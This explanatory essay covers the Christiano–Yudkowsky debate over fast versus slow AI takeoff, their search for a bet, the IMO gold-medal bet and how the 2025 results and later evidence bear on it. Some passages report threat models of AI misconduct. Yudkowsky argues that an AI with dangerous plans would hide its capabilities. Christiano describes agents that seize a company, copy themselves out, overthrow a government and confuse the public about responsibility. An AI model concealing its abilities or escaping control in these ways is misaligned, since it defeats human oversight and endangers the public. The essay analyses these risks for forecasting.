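Christiano's starting point was that before anyone can build an impressive machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one, and even that one is usually worth having. Big leaps happen mostly in fields where few people work, because a small group with a clever idea can overtake a handful of hobbyists. Once a field attracts serious money, thousands of people look for improvements, the easy ones run out, and each new idea adds a smaller share of the total. He called this the difference between an innovation and an industry. He expected AI to develop like semiconductors, cars or solar panels, and thought deep learning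 was already well on its way to becoming an industry.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. There will be AI that is mediocre at this before there is AI that is great at it. His model treats research as the sum of human work and AI work. The AI part is negligible at first but grows faster, and the total starts to bend upward when the two parts are about equal. He guessed that AI's usefulness would be doubling about once a year at that point, rather than once every few weeks. In the simplest version of the model, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on, so that all the later doublings together take twelve months. Even in this gradualist model, then, they all happen within about a year once AI takes over the research. His takeoff is slow because a long period of useful, economically important AI comes before that.

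The fastest scenario he found plausible skips most of that period. In it, AI has little effect on the physical economy until AI research becomes self-accelerating, and factories catch up afterwards. He considered this coherent but rather unlikely.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who often works on such forecasts, added that feedback from AI to AI research can produce wildly accelerating progress without any single great discovery. He argued that someone who also expects one algorithm to produce an unprecedented jump at exactly the same time is predicting a second unusual event, and should consider the combination less likely than the acceleration alone.

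### Why Yudkowsky expected a break

Yudkowsky thought that the essay assumed smoothness and then explained away every exception. One of his counterexamples was the nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each releases 1.001, a difference of only 0.2%, it grows about 22,000-fold. He agreed that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but thought the gap could be a month or an hour.

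Astral Codex Ten found the comparison confusing, because a reactor loses neutrons but an AI has no obvious reason to lose its improvements. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is then already above the threshold, and what matters is how long each improvement takes. This seems right, but an AI may still run out of improvements it can find, which would have much the same effect as losing neutrons.

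Yudkowsky also pointed to technologies that worked suddenly. He said that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas was handling 10 per cent as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew when its predecessors hadn't. Christiano replied that the Wright brothers' machine was nearly useless for travel, and that aircraft became important only after years of heavy investment. He thought nuclear weapons were about the most abrupt case in history, though the Manhattan Project still took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for roughly 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions.

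Yudkowsky cared most about the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily leave a large, easy improvement unmade. AI companies, he argued, want useful systems and will not overlook such an improvement for long. Yudkowsky granted that this might change the shape of the curve of progress, but not that it made the curve smooth. He argued that natural selection had shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains could also do nuclear physics. He concluded that designs that generalise so widely are possible, and that somebody could find one before weaker AI has transformed the economy.

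Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that the economy would give any warning. Regulators can keep a nearly perfect self-driving car off the roads for years, but they could not stop an AI that was about to seize control. An AI with dangerous plans would also have a motive to hide its capabilities. He thought growth would most likely stay at about 5 per cent a year until everybody died within seconds. Christiano and Cotra replied that the industries that matter for takeoff, namely chips, data centres, factories and logistics, are much less regulated than houses and hospitals.

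This part of the dispute weakens Christiano's criterion as a test. If regulation and slow adoption hold down output, the four-year doubling might not occur even if the technology improves smoothly.

### Cotra's questions

Cotra suspected that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the speed of the final stage than they thought. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours or in a couple of years, and the longer figure was roughly Christiano's own estimate. So she asked each of them to spread his probability over that range.

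Yudkowsky and Christiano quickly agreed that an AI able to run away in two hours would come after one that needed two years to do it. Christiano thought it would come years later, while Yudkowsky thought the gap might be very short. Cotra framed the disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to reach superintelligence without human help. For a weak system, that time is infinite. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity straight to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then shrink gradually. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. Cotra's framing stated it clearly but gave them nothing to measure. All three agreed that GPT-3 would never reach superintelligence, however long it ran.

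Her other promising question was whether Yudkowsky would change his mind about AI if the step from chimpanzees to humans came mostly from larger brains, and not from better "software". He said that this would be a very different world and would affect his view of takeoff, so it sounded like a crux. They then spent a long time on elephants and dinosaurs before finding out that they were answering different questions. Yudkowsky had been explaining why the ancestors of humans became intelligent and those other animals didn't, whereas Cotra and Christiano were asking about the step from chimpanzees to humans. His model didn't strictly require a major new algorithm in that step. By the end he said that he was again confused about what the cruxes were.

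### AlphaGo and EfficientZero

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that events like AlphaGo surprise people who reason as Christiano does. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's claim was false and checked it against Go ratings. DeepMind rated AlphaGo's 2017 successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining perhaps 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' progress in about five. Christiano had first guessed that the program was five years ahead of the trend, but after doing the calculation he settled on about ten.

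Christiano conceded that AlphaGo was impressive but didn't think it hurt his view. Very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind arrived with a large team and a great deal of computing power, and his theory permits leaps in neglected fields. Yudkowsky worried that Christiano had chosen his measure with hindsight, and asked whether he had predicted AlphaGo's victory at the time. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it either. He recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance against Lee and that he hadn't disagreed. Neither man had a forecast on record, so each could fit AlphaGo to his own worldview, and the result did little to decide between them.

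Readers had a similar argument over GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how accurately AI predicts the next word of a text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could tell from the accuracy score when a model would become useful. Both points can be true, because people can use a smooth trend to predict when a model will reach a certain score without knowing what a model with that score can do.

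In early November, a new AI system, EfficientZero, became another example in the dispute. It had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Gwern estimated that a sample-efficient version of MuZero, the earlier DeepMind system, would have needed about four times as much play to do as well.

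Christiano did not think the result counted against his view. He guessed that efficiency on this benchmark had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and now fourfold again. Few people worked on the problem. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record, and the new system roughly combined that group's method with MuZero's. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard and failed first, and even then he would have given a result like this a 10 to 20 per cent chance. He added that citing isolated events of that kind does little to support an opponent's view unless that view gave them a higher probability in advance.

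Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's worldview depended on world-changing AI coming from the busy, profitable centre of the field and not from some neglected corner like this one. Christiano agreed that it depended on something like this. He expected far more people and money to be behind the decisive line of research than had gone into language models by 2021. They had found a crux for Christiano, but it was much less of one for Yudkowsky, who had already said that he expected sudden changes and everyone to die even if AGI came from the busy centre.

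### Why they could not find a bet

Christiano had wanted to bet from the first evening. He thought that if Yudkowsky claimed reality kept proving people like Christiano wrong, Yudkowsky should be able to predict what would happen next. Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose.

They tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was half willing to bet on "anything else", but he would not have been surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He also worried that competition might keep revenue low even if the product was extremely useful. Christiano didn't want the bet in that form either, because a sudden jump would have surprised him,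 but a product failing to make money would have surprised him no more than it would Yudkowsky.

Next they looked for a trend they disagreed about. Yudkowsky predicted that the time AI takes to go from competent to superhuman at a task would keep shrinking, as it had between chess and Go. Christiano was delighted and asked him to name a task. But Yudkowsky expected that once someone collected the data and found a shrinking trend, he would claim it as his prediction and Christiano would extrapolate the same line. Both men thought the present world looked just as their own theory predicted, so both forecast the next few years by ordinary extrapolation and got similar answers.

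Yudkowsky expected more upward breaks than Christiano, but he couldn't say where they would be, just as he could not have singled out Go in 2015. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of benchmarks would break upward within two or three years. Even this would have taught them little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that there are 30 independent benchmarks, and that Yudkowsky gives each a 10 per cent chance of a break and Christiano gives it 5. Yudkowsky then expects three breaks and Christiano expects one and a half. If there are two, Yudkowsky gave that result a 23 per cent chance and Christiano 26, so it would barely favour either view. Yudkowsky was also nervous about how Christiano would define a break. And he thought that developers who aim at a benchmark can keep its score on trend after it has stopped measuring what people care about.

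Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about the end of the process, when bets are nearly useless. A bet that world growth would accelerate before superintelligence could pay Christiano years ahead of time, but could pay Yudkowsky only when doom was imminent. Yudkowsky saw only a tiny benefit in being declared right six months before the end. Christiano cared more about those six months, but thought the situation would probably be obvious by then without a bet.

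Yudkowsky proposed working backwards from the final days and asking which earlier events would fit one man's forecast better than the other's. He offered two signs that Christiano was right. The first was spending on a single AI model, which would start to favor Christiano's view above $50 billion and strongly favor it at $10 trillion. The second was fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. He set no deadline for either, so their absence would prove nothing, and he asked Christiano for signs that would favor Yudkowsky's view instead.

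Christiano's best answer was that he would be surprised if one clever idea helped as much as spending four times as much on computing, and that smaller jumps would surprise him as the field grew. He guessed that even the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, had probably not helped that much. He then checked the original paper and found that its gain in translation was worth roughly 100 times the computing power from English to German, and 10 times from English to French. He admitted that this was evidence against him but kept his forecast that such large gains would become rarer. He said it would be significant evidence against his view if, in the following year, DeepMind beat Google's other AI lab at translation with a tenth of the computing power.

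This was the most productive part of the search. Christiano had named specific evidence that would count against his view, checked a past case, and found that it did count against him. This still didn't lead to a bet, because the two would have had to agree on which fields were crowded enough, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures for their most expensive models.

They did find one clear disagreement that November, on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the result favoured Yudkowsky. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed three other events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano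 didn't expect the first at all, and expected the second only after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. Even after months of discussion, Yudkowsky had misjudged Christiano's view on two of the three examples.

Christiano offered to bet on growth. He gave a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of world growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Four years of 10 per cent growth compound to 46 per cent, well short of his four-year doubling. Yudkowsky would win if the end looked too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. Christiano found the terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Other people made a public bet on growth in August 2026.

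### Did Yudkowsky refuse to bet?

One critic on LessWrong later argued that Yudkowsky had been unwilling to bet. According to the critic, Christiano had offered him any question he liked, and Yudkowsky had come up with either the obvious forecast or a claim that nobody could test. It sounded to the critic as though Yudkowsky's models of alignment didn't constrain what he expected to see from one moment to the next. The critic also refused to give him credit for trying to find bets, because outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is trying or only appearing to try.

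A defender of Yudkowsky replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone could have known from physics that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing what rockets would be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky had never claimed to know the year-by-year path. He had offered to bet against a portfolio of Christiano's predictions if Christiano wrote them down, and he had spent hours looking for terms they could both accept. The critic answered that this would have left Christiano taking all the risk, with his forecasts judged against a baseline in Yudkowsky's head.

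The point about the Moon is sound, and a theory can predict an endpoint correctly without predicting the years before it. But such a theory gains no track record from those years. Yudkowsky had said that history kept surprising people like Christiano, and he needed predictions to support that claim. Christiano said he would happily accept that they agreed about all the near-term facts, provided neither then claimed the facts had vindicated him. Yudkowsky did soften the charge, saying that when *he* tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning, it fit the past badly.

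Spectators moved slightly toward Yudkowsky anyway. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave Christiano's criterion a 69 per cent chance, down by about 4 per cent after the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten. In a simple reader survey on a scale from 1, strongly Christiano, to 9, strongly Yudkowsky, the median rose from 5 to 7.

### The evidence by the end of 2026

The milestone Christiano had in mind in 2021 was the point at which people working with AI make progress on AI twice as fast as they would without it. Two leading companies have since given different pictures of how near it is. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46 per cent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks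 that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. These accounts can be reconciled, because agents can finish many more tasks while the whole organisation speeds up only a little if people remain the bottleneck on the rest of the work. But neither company's task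 or code figures measure Christiano's milestone.

Christiano can claim that most of this fits the world he described. He said in 2021 that there would be poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and that they would speed up programming a great deal before the end. AI that is mediocre at AI research has arrived before AI that is great at it. The strongest systems have also come from the crowded, expensive centre of the field, which was the assumption his argument depended on. In 2021 he listed hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research as a sign that things were getting crazy. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Google's parent company planned capital spending of up to $205 billion for the year, though by no means all of that is for automating research.

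Yudkowsky expected world output to stay near its trend while AI became extraordinary, and he can point out that it is still growing at about 3 per cent a year. The two men had also given odds on an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one in three chance that such a proof would come before sustained world growth of 7 per cent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40 per cent if the end came within about five years and 65 per cent if it took longer. A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026, when growth was far below 7 per cent. If the proof counts as automated, Yudkowsky had given this outcome 1.2 to 2 times the probability Christiano had. That is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and Christiano said soon after giving his number that such a proof would not surprise him much.

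Christiano himself now says the warning period could be very short. Wells reports that in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are in control and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year and his view that AI companies should immediately stop work on better algorithms.

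He told Patel that, on the current trajectory, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. If his 10 per cent refers to the same conditions, and a takeover that soon would require such superintelligence, he gives humanity about a 70 per cent chance of keeping control through the superintelligence's first year or so. His alarm is therefore due in large part to how soon such systems may arrive, and does not necessarily mean that he has adopted Yudkowsky's view of how hard they are to align.

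In Christiano's scenario, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it, copies itself out, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the government. This does not require an economic boom first. Christiano stressed that the timing is highly uncertain. He also expects such a system to be able to recruit human allies and confuse the public about who is responsible (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

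Superintelligence within a year would leave no time for a four-year doubling of output beforehand. Christiano's criterion could still technically be met, because new factories take time to build, and output might double over four years after superintelligence before it doubles in a single year. But the doubling would then come too late to serve as a warning. That future closely resembles the software-first takeoff that he described in 2021 as coherent but rather unlikely. He had also said that an AI gold medal at the olympiad might raise his credence in a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

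## The bet on gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to work on three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year, so four complete solutions are sometimes enough, but some years require five.

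In November 2021, while looking for something to bet on, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that can win a gold medal. Christiano first said this was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more by the end of 2025, and said he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. Christiano then studied past problems and medal thresholds, and raised his own estimate to 8 per cent within the week.

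Christiano published the terms in February 2022, after OpenAI reported progress on formal mathematics problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out both forecasts and lists what Christiano would conclude if he lost. He offered Yudkowsky a few weeks to revise his forecast. The stake was reputation, which Christiano measured in bits, and the terms mention no money.

### The terms

Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it within the contest's time limits. He gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, with two exceptions. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

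The rule reflects what he thought machines would find hard. Software can often mechanically solve geometry problems and some kinds of inequality and equation, including ones that take a human real insight. He expected it to do much worse on combinatorics problems that need a new idea, and he felt confident about this forecast. Winning gold depended more on chance, because an AI would get four attempts and one year's exam might happen to be full of problems that suit a machine.

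One reader, who had sat on the jury of another elite contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought Christiano had still put the two probabilities too close together. The reader argued that a purpose-built program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 exam without anything like the ability needed to solve problem 6. Christiano found this quite plausible. In 2025, AI systems did score 35 points without solving problem 6, but they used a more general method than either of them had in mind.

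Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem, so Christiano could not bet against him on the question he cared about more. Christiano was also uneasy about the gold bet because both men thought gold was unlikely and disagreed only about how unlikely. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to take the more unusual position, with his own nearer to 50 per cent.

### What a win was worth

A forecaster gains one *bit of epistemic credit* over a rival by giving an outcome twice the probability that the rival gave it. In general, the credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

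log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

If none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. The payoffs are lopsided because the two men nearly agreed that there would be no gold, so its absence could hardly count in favour of either.

By the same figures, neither man could expect to gain much. If Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was right, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8 per cent was right, his was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. They would have needed about twenty independent bets of this kind for the better forecaster to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano said that such updates are slow going and that a bigger portfolio would be better.

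He also suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than one bit if he won, and invited him to name a higher probability in advance. At 30 per cent, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained log₂(0.30 / 0.08) ≈ 1.9 bits from a gold medal and lost log₂(0.92 / 0.70) ≈ 0.4 bits without one. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 per cent.

In the first version of the post, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight as him if an AI won gold. To see why, suppose an observer trusts the two men equally and averages their forecasts of 16 per cent (Yudkowsky) and 8 per cent (Christiano) to get 12 per cent. After the event, the observer multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. If an AI wins gold, the weights go from 0.5 each to 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for Yudkowsky and 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for Christiano, so Yudkowsky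 now counts for two thirds of the average. If no AI wins gold, Yudkowsky counts for about 48 per cent and Christiano for about 52 per cent.

A reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a ratio of about 1.05 to 1. Another defended the arithmetic but argued for updating less than it implies, because the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano largely agreed. He moved the advice to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. One bit is still the score for this question, but he no longer recommended doubling anyone's weight because of it.

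This was the right correction, and other people's forecasts at the time support it. A reader who worked in deep learning said they would take Yudkowsky's side for different reasons from his, and that most people in the field would go higher than 16 per cent. Manifold, a site where people trade forecasts for play money, opened a market on the bet, and one early trader reported pushing its probability down from 58 per cent to 40. A forecaster at 40 per cent would have gained log₂(0.40 / 0.16) ≈ 1.3 bits over Yudkowsky, more than Yudkowsky stood to gain over Christiano. The market was erratic at first, so I would not rely on the exact number, but a person clearly didn't need Yudkowsky's theory of AI to beat Christiano on this question.

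Other people expected gold much later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a tally in which the median predicted date was 2043 in July 2021 and had moved to 2029 a year later. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also forecast the event.

### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano said in advance how a gold medal might change his forecasts. His credence in transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) might rise from 25 per cent to about 40. His credence in a fast takeoff might rise from 30 per cent to 50, because a gold medal would suggest that the pace of progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on slow, smooth growth in model size. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general, and he would give some credit to Yudkowsky's view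 that the future is hard to predict.

If Christiano gives gold an 8 per cent chance overall, and a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, he must give gold a chance of 0.40 × 0.08 / 0.25 ≈ 13 per cent if transformative AI is coming by then and 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.75 ≈ 6 per cent if it isn't. Four olympiads without a gold should then have lowered his 25 per cent only to about 24. The same calculation for takeoff gives a fall from 30 to 28. Winning the bet should therefore have changed Christiano's views much less than losing it, as is true for anyone who bets against an event they think unlikely.

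Christiano also said what the bet could not test. It was mostly a check on one intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods there, so the result would be little evidence about the nature of intelligence. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden advance would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, and the work had too little economic value to test his claims about investment. Those were the main subjects of the takeoff dispute.

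He also said that a bronze or silver medal, to which he gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance, would not change his estimates. If AI won gold in only some of the four years, and without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but by less. The latter happened, so 40 and 50 per cent are best read as upper limits on what he had committed to.

### Before the olympiad or by the end of 2025?

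The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this was a foolish obstacle that could make the forecast fail even if the technology existed, so he restated his 16 per cent as the chance of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's write-up dropped the public release but still required somebody to build the AI before the olympiad. A system finished in October 2025 could have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

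The Manifold market had the same problem. Its creator promised to resolve it as "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and in July 2024 he changed the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Traders then argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper, as long as it had never seen the questions. One worried that a bettor might say he had been right in spirit but wrong by the letter, which would leave everybody else stuck. Early in 2025 Christiano told them he would now judge only on that year's olympiad.

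Shortly before the 2025 contest he posted a much longer ruling on the market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough problems for gold. His main conditions were these:

- The AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary prose, but it had to submit a single proof for each problem, and only complete solutions would count.
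- It had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. If a company gave no running time and its system seemed to need enormous computing power, Christiano would assume that it had taken longer.
- The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems. It could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, though it could divide its computers among a hundred approaches during a single attempt.
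- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

Christiano admitted that the deadline was the largest source of confusion. In his view the bet followed the Grand Challenge's timing, because he had given 8 per cent to that precise version and Yudkowsky had never corrected it. But he wouldn't have thought it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory if an AI solved the 2025 paper later that year, since the two would then have been predicting different events. He guessed that he would have given the looser version 10 per cent, which would have cut Yudkowsky's gain to log₂(0.16 / 0.10) ≈ 0.7 bits.

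Three and a half years after publishing the terms, the two men still hadn't agreed on what they were betting on. The disagreement didn't matter, because the winning systems met the stricter wording.

The "N/A" label on some copies of the market page appears to belong to a separate "sweepstakes" version, in which traders could win cash, rather than to mean that the question was never settled. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader asks why that version has closed and is told that its criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes and that the site had set it up in haste. A copy from January 2025 already shows "N/A", with a resolution date of 9 December, so the label cannot refer to the result of the 2025 olympiad.

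### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Google DeepMind came close in 2024. Its specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. According to the programmer Simon Willison, people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Silver did not count for Yudkowsky under the terms of the bet, and a gold would not have counted either, because the systems ran for too long.

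Traders grew confident after that, and by January 2025 the market had reached about 85 per cent. It fell to 45 per cent shortly before the contest. Traders worried that the exam might not suit machines, that four and a half hours might be too short, or that DeepMind might choose not to run its system under contest conditions.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Both used experimental language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in prose, within the time limit and without tools or internet access. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Three former olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and all had to agree on the scores, according to the company's announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. The olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar,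 confirmed the result. A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with one another or with human scores when the companies had not disclosed their methods in advance. He pointed out that a team of students would also do much better if its leader could submit only the best of many parallel attempts. This is a good objection to the claim that AI now equalled a gold medallist, but it matters less for the bet, because Christiano had already decided how much parallel work and self-grading he would allow.

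A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that Christiano had confirmed the result and that the market had resolved to "yes". Yudkowsky had won his bit. Problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, which made it the hardest one under Christiano's rule, and his 4 per cent forecast for the hardest problem was not contradicted at that olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* called the overall outcome less than clear-cut for this reason. The gold result was unambiguous, but it involved a good deal of luck. If the threshold had been one point higher, the same five solutions would have won silver and Christiano would have collected his eighth of a bit.

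Neither man appears to have said publicly how much the result changed his views. This is a pity in Christiano's case, because he had committed in advance, with unusual care, to how he would update. His forecasts have since shifted by much more than he promised, but he attributed his alarm in November 2026 to developments much more recent than the olympiad.

### Christiano's account of his mistake

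In the July 2025 ruling, before he knew that he had lost, Christiano explained where he thought he had gone wrong. In his view, his first reaction in 2021, that gold by 2025 was out of the question, had been a poor judgement about olympiad problems. He had competed at the olympiad himself, and he believed people commonly overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He corrected most of this error within days by reading old olympiad papers, without any new evidence about AI, so he didn't regard that part of the mistake as a failure of AI forecasting.

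He suspected that the first reaction still influenced his final number, because he wanted to be consistent. But he didn't think this was the main explanation. Public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021, and an event given an 8 per cent chance should require roughly that much progress.

He also blamed *adverse selection*, because Yudkowsky had picked the claim he most disagreed with. If a forecaster makes a hundred reasonable estimates and a few careless ones, an opponent looking for something to bet on will tend to find the careless ones, and winning a bet on one of them is little evidence about the rest. The point is sound, and Christiano made it before the contest, so he can't have invented it to excuse a defeat. But it applies to almost any bet that one side chooses. A better design would let each side pick half the questions. The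 two men had looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could take the same kind of risk, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

Christiano was also wrong about the method. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when solving four problems was enough. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, ad hoc combinatorics problems, and he was right about that on the 2025 exam, but language models did well enough on the other problems to win gold.

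The route to gold makes the result harder to read as a victory for Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress. By 2025 theorem proving was no longer neglected. Large language models from two of the richest developers reached gold, and they did so after a fairly regular series of steps. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, listed benchmarks that take the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and now, for olympiad problems, 100 minutes. One mathematician wrote that AI had reached problems of this length right on schedule. Progress was faster than Christiano had expected, but it looks more like the smooth curve he defended than the sudden break Yudkowsky defended.

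### How much the medal showed

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued soon afterwards that the result revealed little that was new. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for what he calls "brutal" ones. The five problems that AI solved were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. Problem 6, which it did not solve, was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other exam had included at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had been rated 50. The exam could therefore show little more than that the hardest problems AI could solve were somewhere between medium and brutal.

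AI had already reached the lower end of that range. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. Testers also gave the 2025 paper to models already on sale. The best model solved the problem rated 25 in one of four attempts and got substantial partial credit on both problems rated 15.

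Epoch AI then read the proofs and found nothing in them that looked new. Problem 3, about a function whose values must satisfy a divisibility condition, can be solved by repeatedly trying obvious numbers, such as primes. Problem 1 asks about lines that cover a triangular grid of points. A human can see, and explain in a sentence, that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach that conclusion, apparently because they couldn't picture it. No language model found the right numerical answer to problem 6.

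This is a largely convincing account of what the contest added to the evidence available a month earlier. It doesn't reduce Christiano's loss, though, because he made his forecast in 2021. If AI could already solve medium olympiad problems before the contest, then most of the progress he had thought unlikely had happened by then. Epoch AI's ratings do bear on how lucky Yudkowsky was, because the same systems might well have solved only four problems if problem 3 had been of typical difficulty.

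Epoch AI conceded that the models had become more reliable. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no computer can check automatically. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had noted that language models were weak at proofs because developers mostly trained them on problems with short answers. Greg Burnham, whose predictions Epoch AI had published, said afterwards that he hadn't expected them to improve at proofs so soon. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* emphasized this point most, arguing that the medal mattered less than that a general-purpose model had won it, since the same training might work wherever answers are hard to check.

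One reader of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* thought that proofs were a poor test of that idea, because a program can in principle translate any proof into formal language and verify it, which nobody can do with a business plan. Another said the medal was no news to anyone who had been paying attention, and someone replied that the market had stood at only about 40 per cent. The reply was fair, but a market price can also be low because traders doubt that a company will follow the rules or that the exam will be easy.

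AI remained unable to solve the hardest contest problems for a while longer. Epoch AI later ran the public version of Google's model ten times on each of two very hard problems from the 2024 olympiad, and it never solved either. In the week of the medals, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas high-quality research takes months or years. He thought AI would probably overcome many of the obstacles to such research within his career. Epoch AI had been right that the 2025 exam was compatible with a wide range of abilities, but its easy problems and its one very hard problem gave little indication of how quickly AI would move through that range.

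## Bets on AI timelines, economic growth and human extinction

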